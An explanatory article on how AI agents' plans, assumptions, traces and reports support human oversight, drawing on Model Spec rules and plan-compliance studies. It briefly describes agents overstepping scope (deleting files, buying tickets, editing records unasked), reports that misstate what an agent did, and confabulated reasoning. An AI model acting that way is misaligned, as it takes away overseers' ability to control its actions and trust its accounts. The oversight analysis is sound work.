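# Legible Work Records for AI Agents: Plans, Tool Choices, Assumptions and Reports

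## What a record of an agent's work is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools to search files, query databases, run programs and send messages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent takes a request such as "submit the receipts from my business trip" and works out which steps it needs. The person who made the request usually sees only the beginning and the end, and the steps in between are lost unless some part of the system records them.

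A work record is everything an agent leaves for others to read about its work: its plan, the assumptions it stated, the log of its actions and its final report. People want these records because someone has to check the result, find the cause if it is wrong, and answer to anyone it harmed.

### How an agent works

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the model's tool calls, sets the model's permissions and can log the model's actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists the tools and the environment as two further components, because the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

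Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. It contains the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools, and notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The model then generates either a tool call, which is a request to a program (for example, to list the files in a folder), or a message to the user. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle stops when the model generates a message to the user. Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical closing message. This message only marks the end of the turn. The agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine,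 so a reader who wants to know what changed has to look beyond the message.

An agent's steps depend on what its tools return, so nobody can write them all out in advance. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to file travel expenses, and Claude plans to transcribe each receipt, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category and submit the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

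A single request can therefore set off many steps. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured ordinary use by analysing about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and Claude produced about 2,400 words per turn. At those rates, a session comes to about 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

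These percentages are estimates, because an AI classifier read the transcripts and assigned each decision to the person or to Claude. They also cover only interactive sessions, which people watch most closely. Anthropic left out non-interactive sessions, which it calls a substantial share of activity. In the sessions it studied, the users with the most expertise in the task handed over the most work at a time, so the people best able to judge the work also had the most to read. Experts handed over 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

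According to The Decoder, the median stretch of work in Claude Code without human intervention was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Some projects run much longer. Anthropic has announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote over 11 days, working largely on its own. Agents may also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of the model working in parallel, so the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow.

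### The four parts of the record

Suppose a company tells an agent to email a renewal notice to customers whose contract ends in January. Of the 10,000 records in the customer database, 1,150 show a January end date, 8,790 show a different date, and 60 show no end date. Some of those 60 customers may well have contracts that end in January, but the instruction doesn't cover them. Each notice is also a side effect, a change in the world caused by the agent's actions, and is hard to take back once sent.

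The agent's work on this task could leave four kinds of text behind.

| Part | In the renewal example | Writer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps: find the contracts, fill in the notice, send it | Model | User, before the work starts |
| Assumptions | How the agent treats the 60 records without an end date | Model, if it states them | User; later an auditor |
| Trace | The database query, its result, each call to the mail program | Harness | Operator, auditor |
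| Report | How many notices went out, and to whom | Model | User; sometimes an affected customer |

The model writes the plan, even when the harness stores it. Bolin shows that the Codex harness gives the model a planning tool with two fields, one for the plan and an optional one for an explanation, which the model fills in as it would for any other tool call. The harness can therefore record when the model submitted a plan and what it contained, but this doesn't show whether the plan is good or whether the agent will follow it. A plan can also define the scope of autonomy, the agreed limits within which the agent may act without asking.

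Assumptions are the part most likely to be missing. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) notes that requests nearly always leave gaps, because people don't want to recount their whole biography to get help with a cake. The model fills the gaps with defaults, and nothing in the loop forces it to mention them. In the renewal example, the model makes an assumption whether it leaves out the 60 customers or writes to them. If it never states that assumption, the only sign may be a query in the trace for January dates that returns 1,150 rows.

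The trace is the time-ordered log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. If the company's mail program takes one message at a time, the trace of this small errand will contain more than a thousand entries. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Late in a long task, the model is therefore working from a condensed version of its history. An operator who wants the full trace has to save it outside the prompt.

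The report is the closing message, and for many users it is the only part they read.

This division roughly follows the order in which people need the information. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) list what an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do and is about to do, what it is doing, whether it changed anything along the way, and whether it reached the goal. The plan, trace and report cover most of that list, but assumptions fit it less well. Bansal and colleagues treat goals and preferences as information the user has to give the agent, and an assumption is what the model substitutes for something the user never told it.

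The readers want different things. The user, here the sales manager who gave the instruction, wants to know whether the job is done and whether anything needs attention. The operator, which Shavit and colleagues call the system deployer, is the organisation that builds and runs the system around the model. It may be the user's own company or a software supplier, and it wants to find faults. An auditor reads the record later, perhaps after a complaint, and needs it to be complete more than convenient. The affected outsider, here the customer who received a notice by mistake or never received one, normally sees no part of the record.

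The model writes the plan, the assumptions and the report about its own work. Only the trace comes from the software that runs what the model writes, so the other parts have to be checked against it. But a message from the model that appears in the trace proves only that the model wrote it, not that the message is true.

### Legible, auditable and faithful

A record is auditable if it is detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the agent's actions later. It is legible if the people who have to judge the work, including users and outsiders as well as engineers, can understand the reasoning behind the plan, the choice of tools and the steps in between. A record can easily have one property without the other. For example, a thousand log entries in machine format are auditable but of little use to a sales manager. An auditor could reconstruct almost nothing from a two-line report, even if it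 is legible.

Legibility, unlike auditability, also depends on the reader. The same trace may be clear to the operator's engineers but not to the customer, so it makes little sense to call a record legible without saying to whom.

In robotics, "legible" has an older and narrower meaning. A motion or plan is legible if an observer can infer its goal from it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) expresses this definition mathematically.

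Faithfulness is a different kind of property because it concerns truth. A plan, explanation or report is faithful if it matches what the agent did and why the agent did it. Readers can often check whether it matches what the agent did. For example, if the expenses agent reports that it compared the hotel charge with company policy, but the trace contains no call that opened the policy, anyone with the trace can see that the report is unfaithful.

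It is much harder to establish why the agent acted as it did, since no tool call records this. The obvious source of evidence is the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while reasoning, before it answers or acts. Shavit and colleagues saw its appeal but warned that models sometimes do not rely on this text when they reason, so it could give users a false sense of security. They also thought that asking the agent afterwards was likely to produce "confabulated reasoning", a justification made up after the event.

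That warning applies to legibility too. Making a record easier to read does not make it more accurate, and a clear, well-organised account that is wrong will probably mislead more people than a log nobody can follow.

### Where the idea comes from

Shavit and colleagues approach legibility by asking who is to blame when an agent causes harm. They imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that made the model could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of spending, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can blame the others. The paper proposes baseline practices for each party, so that after an accident people can see who didn't follow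 them.

"Legibility of Agent Activity" is one of its seven practices. Its most concrete proposal is a ledger, a list of the agent's actions that the deployer gives to the user. A ledger slows the agent down far less than asking for approval at each step and can cover many more actions. Shavit and colleagues say that actions people can review only afterward should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The renewal notices do not fit that condition well. Shavit and colleagues also foresaw that agents' written reasoning, already thousands of words per action in some systems, might become too much for a user to keep up with.

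*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers a wider set of readers, including regulators and other third parties as well as users. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three measures: identifiers that show others they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. In a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan argues that logs are useful because some harmful behaviour becomes recognisable only long after it occurs, when monitoring can no longer catch it. Deployers are the natural party to keep the logs, because they tend to have access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

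Chan concedes that this argument weakens when people run agents on their own hardware, because there is then no deployer in between. The logs also reveal a lot about the users. One remedy he suggests is to record less, since it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. In the renewal example, such a log would show that the agent queried the customer database but not which customers it found. That protects the customers' privacy but makes the log much less useful to anyone asking about the 60.

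By 2025 the companies that build agents had put similar ideas into their own principles. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) includes the principle that an agent's actions, and where feasible its planning, must be observable. It calls for logs of the inputs, the tools, the parameters passed to them, the outputs and ideally the intermediate reasoning, and for those logs to be protected because they can contain sensitive data. It also asks developers to state whether each action only reads information or changes something. In the renewal task, that label would distinguish one harmless database query from sending 1,150 emails.

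Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to reduce customer churn and is baffled when it starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. The manager can understand this, and check the underlying data, only if the agent explains that customers whose sales representatives sit in a noisy open office leave more often. Claude Code already showed its planned actions as a to-do checklist that users could question or change while it worked. It was hard to decide how much to show, because people need enough detail to judge whether the agent is on track but miss the important items when there are too many irrelevant ones. Anthropic said it aimed for a middle ground and expected to keep adjusting it.

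## The plan shown before the agent acts

A plan lets people correct an agent before it changes anything. In the renewal example, the sales manager can strike out a line of the plan in seconds. Once the notices have gone out, the manager can only send another email to apologise.

How much this chance is worth depends on what the plan contains. An agent with the renewal task might offer this:

> I'll find the customers whose contracts are about to end, prepare the renewal notice and send it to them. I'll take care to avoid mistakes and let you know when I'm done.

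The manager would probably approve this plan, because it only rephrases the instruction. It would fit equally well whether the agent wrote to 1,150 customers or added the 60 without an end date and wrote to 1,210, so nobody could use it afterwards to show that the agent had departed from the plan.

### What a checkable plan contains

A plan is checkable if the reader can find a mistake in it before the agent acts or tell afterward whether the agent followed it, which requires more than a list of steps.

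The plan starts with the goal as the agent understands it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, mentions an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks for help to "clean up my desktop". Anthropic describes a milder case, in which an agent told to organise some files deletes those it thinks are duplicates and moves the rest into new folders. One sentence about the intended result would have exposed either misunderstanding. In the renewal task, the goal should name the year as well as the month.

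The steps need an order, mainly because some are hard to undo. The agent should check for wrong addresses before it sends the notices, because checking afterwards is nearly useless.

The plan should next list the tools and access the agent needs. An agent that can only read the customer database cannot damage it, even if its plan is bad. Claude users can set a rule for each kind of action (always allow, ask first, or block). In Anthropic's example, the agent reads a calendar freely but asks before sending an invitation. The plan should also state what the agent cannot access. If the renewal agent cannot see the billing system, the manager needs to know that it cannot tell which customers have already renewed. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

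The plan should list expected side effects on their own lines. Some are obvious, such as purchases, emails and deleted files. OpenAI also counts wider permissions, work handed to another agent, and web requests that contain private data. In one of its examples, a user asks about a tax credit and gives an income and a social security number. The assistant finds a page that recommends a "verification" link whose address contains both numbers. Opening the link would send both numbers to a stranger, although the agent would seem only to be reading a web page.

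Finally, the plan should list the points where the agent will stop and the findings that would change its approach. A stop can depend on an amount or a kind of action. Anthropic suggests that an expenses agent might flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never submit a claim without confirmation. A change of approach depends on what the tools return, such as the nightly hotel cap in the same example.

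With all this in it, the renewal plan might read:

> Goal: send the standard renewal notice, once, to every customer whose contract ends between 1 and 31 January 2027.
>
> 1. Select the customers by contract end date. I have already run this search, which changed nothing. It found 1,150 contracts that end in January, 8,790 that end at another time and 60 with no end date.
> 2. Leave out the 60 with no end date and give you their names, so you can decide about them.
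> 3. Fill in the notices and show you five finished examples.
> 4. Once you approve the examples, send 50 notices, check for returned mail, then send the other 1,100.
>
> Access: I need to read the customer database and send mail from the sales address. I don't need to change any customer record. I can't see the billing system, so I don't know who has already renewed.
>
> Side effects: I will send 1,150 emails, which I can't take back.
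>
> If more than three of the first 50 notices come back, or if I haven't finished by 6 pm today, I'll stop and ask you what to do. If the number of January contracts has changed by the time I start, I'll send you a new plan.

The manager can check this plan against things the agent doesn't know. If 10,000 yearly contracts were spread evenly, about 830 would end each month, so 1,150 is plausible only if January is a busy month. The manager will know whether it is. The manager may also know that a few hundred customers renewed early, in which case the line about the billing system prevents an embarrassing mistake. The manager can also now decide what to do about the 60 customers without an end date, whom the vague plan didn't mention.

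The plan is useful to the other readers too. An operator could set the harness to refuse any email beyond the planned 1,150. An auditor could count the messages in the trace and compare the total with the plan.

Some work comes before the plan, since the agent had to search the database to write it. This is safe as long as the agent can only read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can by default read the files in its folder without asking, but it needs approval before it changes any of them.

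The checkable plan is several times as long as the vague one, but it still omits much, including the wording of the database query and how the agent fills in the template. The manager has no decision to make about those details. An engineer reviewing the same task might want to see the query most of all, since a mistake in it would affect every notice.

### The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec

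Approving a plan also settles how far the agent may go on its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as a setting in which the model is expected to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The version of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025 turned this into a rule. Since nobody wants to confirm every step of a long task, OpenAI required the user and the model to share a clear understanding of the scope of autonomy. The scope had to define:

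- which sub-goals the model may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as time, money or access to data, and how to trade them off against one another;
- when the model must pause for clarification or approval.

A product's design can set the scope of the agent's work. If a programmer has turned on an option that applies code changes automatically and asks for a fix, the model may edit the code without further discussion. For complex tasks, the model can instead negotiate the scope with the user, as a consulting firm submits a description of the work before it begins.

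OpenAI advises drafting a scope that gives the model as little breadth and access as the task allows. This follows a principle from computer security, where each program gets only the permissions it needs. But if the scope is too narrow, the model has to keep asking for trivial permissions, and the user may get into the habit of confirming everything. OpenAI therefore recommends focusing the user's attention on the most consequential uncertainties about what they want.

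Once both sides had agreed on a scope, the model had to keep to it even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Suppose the renewal agent finds 40 misspelled addresses in the database. Correcting them would help the company, but its plan ruled out changing any customer record, so the agent would have to ask first. The rule also forbade hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting sub-agents and self-modification unless an instruction explicitly authorised them. If the model handed work to other agents, they had to respect the same scope and any later order to stop.

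OpenAI wanted the scope written down in a semi-structured record, so that software could check it, enforce it and support a later audit. It suggested five fields and illustrated the negotiation with a business trip. A user asks for a trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant still replies with a short plan before booking anything. OpenAI did not fill in the record for this trip, but the middle column below shows how it could look. The right-hand column shows a possible record for the renewal notices.

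| Field | London trip | Renewal notices |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Flight, hotel and transport booking | Customer database, mail program |
| tool_constraints | Saved travel account only | Database: read only. Mail: 1,150 messages at most |
| max_cost | $4,000 | $0 |
| latest_time | 24 hours from approval | 6 pm today |
| additional_details | Arrive 15 March, leave 18 March, three nights near Canary Wharf, non-stop flights assumed | Leave out the 60 customers without an end date |

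The fields suit the trip better than they suit the notices. Money measures well what could go wrong with a booking. The notices cost nothing to send, so the limit that protects the customers has to go under the constraints on the mail tool. The instruction about the 60 customers is therefore free text, which a harness cannot enforce as easily as a number.

Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This prevents a forgotten agent from working indefinitely, but it can interrupt a task at a bad moment. If the timer runs out after the agent has sent 700 notices, the agent needs a list of who received one, or the next attempt will write to the same people twice. Under a companion rule on side effects, OpenAI wanted the model to prepare for a failed plan or a sudden shutdown before taking irreversible steps, for instance by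 making backups, doing a trial run, or documenting what it had done and how to reverse it. OpenAI also preferred milder versions of the same action. In its example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them.

The London plan saves its reader trouble, but it has gaps. It includes the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights but gives no source for the $4,000 budget, and the user never mentioned a sum. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so arriving on 15 March means leaving on the 14th, but the plan doesn't include that date. The user also wrote "I need meetings near Canary Wharf", which probably explains the choice of hotel but could be a request to arrange meetings, which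 the plan doesn't mention. It also leaves out whether the user can cancel the bookings. A busy traveller could easily approve the plan without noticing these gaps.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The current Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI rewrote it because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

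The Model Spec's rule on controlling and communicating side effects moved from Root, the top level of authority, to User between the August and October versions, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). No instruction in a conversation can override a Root principle, but the user can explicitly set aside a User-level one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the demotion but relayed an assessment by the AI model Opus that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That is mostly right about the agent's actions, since the 2025 rules already allowed the sales manager to widen the scope and tell the agent to write to all 10,000 customers. But if a user can waive the whole principle, they can also waive the agent's duty to tell people about side effects,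 and the customers who receive the emails have no say in that.

According to 日本時事新聞, the new text now requires the model to get explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. The manager's instruction clearly covers the renewal notices, but it wouldn't cover a discount that the agent decided to offer hesitant customers. Many cases fall between these two, and the model has to judge for itself whether an effect is large enough to need permission.

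Another addition requires the model to keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. The rule is in a new section on using memories and other context, according to 日本時事新聞. In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give it too much weight, so the approved response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception. A plan that followed this rule would mark the $4,000 in the London example as a guess, just as it marks the non-stop flights.

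Mowshowitz also points to a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating the forbidden step or taking an indirect route. The instruction to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, stays at the Root level. He mainly complains that many of the examples added in the new version have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases. A task like the renewal notices would be a harder test of the scope rules, because the main action is plainly authorised and the doubt concerns 60 of the 10,000 records.

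The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's agents usually produce such plans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways of training them on it.

### Plans in current products

Anthropic's 2025 framework puts less emphasis on agreement in advance and more on the user's ability to step in at any time. Claude Code users can stop the agent, redirect it, or give it lasting permission for routine tasks. The live to-do list is part of the same approach.

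The customer-churn example shows why a list that changes during the work is useful. The agent could not have planned at the start to message the facilities team, because the idea came from data showing 40% higher churn among customers of representatives in the open office. A manager who sees this reasoning, rather than only the item "contact facilities", can challenge it. For example, the company might put its newest representatives in the open office, and customers might be leaving because those representatives are inexperienced.

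The renewal task shows why Anthropic found the level of detail hard to settle. A single "send notices" item hides more than a thousand irreversible actions, while a separate item for each notice would make the item about the 60 customers easy to miss. It probably makes sense to give the most detail to steps that are hard to undo or that the user wouldn't expect, and to describe the rest briefly.

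When a task needs dozens of actions, asking for permission at each one slows the work, and people sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. By April 2026 Anthropic had introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code to address this. The agent presents the whole plan, which the user can review, edit and approve before the agent acts, and the user can still intervene later. Anthropic says that people tend to want to exercise their judgement on the overall strategy, though it gives no figures. The drawback is that a single approval covers every action in the plan, so a mistake that the user might have caught at the tenth permission request will get through if it is not visible in the plan.

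The number of separate requests is likely to fall further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a default setting for the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions that allows longer autonomous work and is meant to catch more dangerous commands. What the user reads at the start matters more when there are fewer interruptions during the work.

Research agents use a similar arrangement for a less risky task. When Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini app in December 2024, the agent drew up a multi-step research plan that the user could revise or approve before the search began. Such a plan lists questions to investigate and needs little detail about side effects, because the agent mostly reads. The main risk of a bad plan is a report on the wrong question. Users can correct the plan without technical knowledge by adding or deleting questions.

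In its 2025 guide *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, OpenAI instructs the coding agent to keep its plan in a file during programming tasks that take many hours. The file has sections for progress, surprises and discoveries, a decision log, and a final review of the results. The agent updates it while working and records the reason for each decision. Because the file is separate from the conversation, it remains intact when Codex condenses a long history, and another agent or a human programmer can use it to take over the work.

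When an agent keeps rewriting its plan, someone who approved an earlier version can't tell from the current file whether the agent followed the plan they approved. For example, if the agent changes step four and then carries out the new step four, the file and the actions match. The reader also needs the old version. Programmers usually have it because their tools store every change to a file, but a sales manager looking at a to-do list may see only the latest version.

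### What happens when people review plans

All these designs assume that people who read a plan will notice its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, CHI 2025) tested this assumption with 248 people, who worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people took part in planning, execution, both or neither, and measured the results and people's trust in the agent.

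The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in when necessary during execution. But participants easily misplaced their trust when a plan only seemed plausible. Reviewing the plan therefore could not reliably replace paying attention to the work itself, which counts against any product that treats one early approval as sufficient.

The study has limits. The participants had none of their own money at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would at home. They were also checking tasks the researchers had given them, whereas the sales manager knows the company's customers and might notice an odd number. On the other hand, the tasks were short and familiar, and plans for a day's programming work are harder to judge.

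Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI gives the user more control over the plan. The user can add, delete and rewrite steps before the agent starts, and help it later if it gets stuck. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about the tasks. The result supports the claim that an agent benefits from information that only its user has. But the comparison covers all the help the simulated user gave, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from editing plans. The simulated user was also a language model, which doesn't get bored or skim. The experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence on whether a real user will notice that information is missing.

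A plan can be wrong and still look sensible because readers compare it with their own idea of the task, which may contain the same mistake. Suppose the end date in the customer database comes from the original contract, and the company records extensions somewhere else. The steps of the checkable renewal plan would still be reasonable and in the right order, but the 1,150 customers would include people whose contracts run for another two years. The exact figure might make the mistake harder to catch, because readers could take it as a sign that somebody has looked carefully.

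Omissions are also hard to spot because people reading a list tend to check the items on it. In the London example, a traveller can see at a glance that the hotel is in the right district, but has to think of the cancellation terms unprompted. Editing the plan doesn't necessarily help, because a person can improve the wording of the listed steps without asking whether one is missing.

The best protection is probably to include something in the plan that the reader can check against what they already know. In the renewal plan, the five finished notices do this better than the total. The manager may not know whether 1,150 is the right total, but will recognise a customer who signed a two-year extension last month. Five examples will usually miss a rare mistake, though. If only one contract in a hundred has the wrong date, a random sample of five has about a 5% chance of including one.

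## Whether agents do what their plans say

Even if the sales manager approves the renewal plan and every line of it is right, usually nothing forces the agent to follow it. The plan is text in the prompt, and the harness will run the next tool call whether or not it matches the plan.

### Why a plan is only advice

An agent's model chooses each step afresh from the whole prompt, whereas an ordinary program executes its instructions in order. The prompt contains the plan along with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning, so Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call the plan advisory in *From Plan to Action*. They suspect its influence fades as the prompt fills up, because language models make poorer use of material far back in a long text.

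When the renewal agent fills in its first notice, the plan is a large part of what it reads. By the 800th, the plan is a smaller part because the agent is also reading a log of everything it has sent so far. If the harness has condensed the history, as Codex does, the model may be working from a summary that omits the instruction to stop at 6 pm.

### Measuring how closely an agent follows a plan

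Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents whose standing instructions include a four-phase plan for fixing bugs. The agent should find and read the relevant code (navigation), write a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), change the code (patch) and test the change (validation). They examined 21,120 runs by four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The tasks were real bug reports from two public test sets, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The runs covered eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations of the standard plan.

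Software assigned each action to a phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand to check it, and their labels and the software's agreed almost perfectly. Four scores, none higher than 1, then describe each run:

- Phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ planned phases
- Order compliance = longest sequence of planned phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ planned phases
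- Phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ different phases in the plan and the run combined
- Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

The last score is the geometric mean of the other three, so a very low value in one of them pulls the whole score down.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the scores with two faulty runs. In one, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on a test for the bug and looked at the code only in steps 5 to 7. It changed the code at step 8 and began validation at step 10. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. In plan order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence in that list has three numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. If the run contains nothing outside the plan, phase fidelity is 1 and plan compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

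In the other run, the agent read code for three steps, changed it at step 4 and submitted the result. It completed only two of the four phases, so phase compliance is 0.5. Those two were in the right order, but order compliance is also 0.5 because the formula still divides by four. The agent added no phases of its own, so phase fidelity is 1 and plan compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both phase compliance and order compliance, while misplacing one lowers only order compliance. Neither run fixed the bug, so even a plan compliance score of 0.91 doesn't guarantee good work.

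The scores also don't reflect the consequences of a deviation. Suppose the renewal plan has four phases: select the customers, show five examples, send 50 notices as a trial, and send the rest. An agent that skips the examples scores about 0.83. Another agent completes all four phases but also corrects the 40 misspelled addresses without asking, and it scores about 0.93. The measure is useful for comparing thousands of runs, but an auditor who relied on it for a single run could miss an unauthorised change.

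### What happened when the plan changed

Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate of all four models. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, although it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently guide an agent that doesn't stick to it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little and still went through many of the same phases, presumably because they had learned to do so in training. High scores for following a plan are therefore harder to interpret, since an agent may match its plan out of habit.

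After allowing for luck, Liu and colleagues found that each model also fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. Under the standard plan, the agents wrote faulty tests for these bugs and then kept changing the code, without success, to pass them. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the models may have memorized the fixes during training.

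Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did without a plan, and their success rates fell notably. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation. Some of the overall decline came from formatting errors. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 cases, and the harness couldn't run them. Plan reviewers still have reason to look for missing steps, because an agent may stop doing something useful when its plan leaves it out.

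When the harness repeated the plan in the prompt every five steps, success rose for all four models. Measured compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so the benefit can't have come entirely from keeping the phases in order. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped the agents from going off task, for instance into unrelated folders.

One variation required the agent to summarise its changes before submitting them. Most of the models worked much as before, and plan compliance barely changed for three of the four. Adding a step at the start was riskier. When the plan required agents to run the project's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3's success fell, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. Asking an agent for a short account at the end therefore probably disrupts its work little, at least on coding tasks of this size.

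The link between compliance and success is weaker than these results might suggest. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in the runs that fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less closely in successful runs because it often fixed easy bugs without reproducing them first. Even where the link is clear, causation could run in either direction, since an agent that gets stuck may never reach validation.

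### When the agent writes the plan

SWE-agent's designers wrote the plan in that study, but in products such as Claude Code, the agent writes its own. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves, using three models on four sets of tasks. Each model wrote a plan, received it back in its prompt and then worked step by step as usual.

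A program compared each plan with the actions that followed. A run passed if every planned step that involved an action occurred in the stated order, even if the agent took other actions in between. The share of runs that passed was as follows.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: chores in a simulated home | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web: tasks on websites | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
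| SWE-bench Verified: bug fixes | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena: tasks on test websites | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three sets, but this range excludes Gemma's result on bug fixes. WebArena was the only set on which any model kept the order in more than half of its runs.

Agents followed longer plans less reliably. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept the planned order in 91.7% of runs with fewer than four planned steps, 49.6% with four or five, 4.8% with six or seven, and none with eight or more. Part of this decline is expected, because each added step is another chance to deviate. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned would complete a five-step plan intact about 33% of the time and a ten-step plan about 11% of the time. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are close to these figures, at 39.2% for four or five steps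 and 10.0% for eight to ten. Gemma's rate on ALFWorld falls much more steeply, so length seems to cause additional problems there.

The models in both studies are small or more than a year old, and stronger ones may keep to their plans better. But the plans were also short. DeepSeek's averaged about five or six steps, while a day's programming could easily need dozens.

### Making software enforce the plan

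Oota and colleagues then took control of the sequence away from the model. Instead of putting the whole plan in the prompt and hoping for the best, the software handed out the work according to one of four methods. The simplest used a fixed list, with no changes allowed. The step-by-step method let the model revise the rest of the plan after each result. A third method divided the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. The last wrote several competing plans, carried out each from a fresh start and had another model pick the best attempt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rates were:

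| Tasks | Plan in prompt only | Fixed list | Step by step | Subgoals | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| WebArena | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

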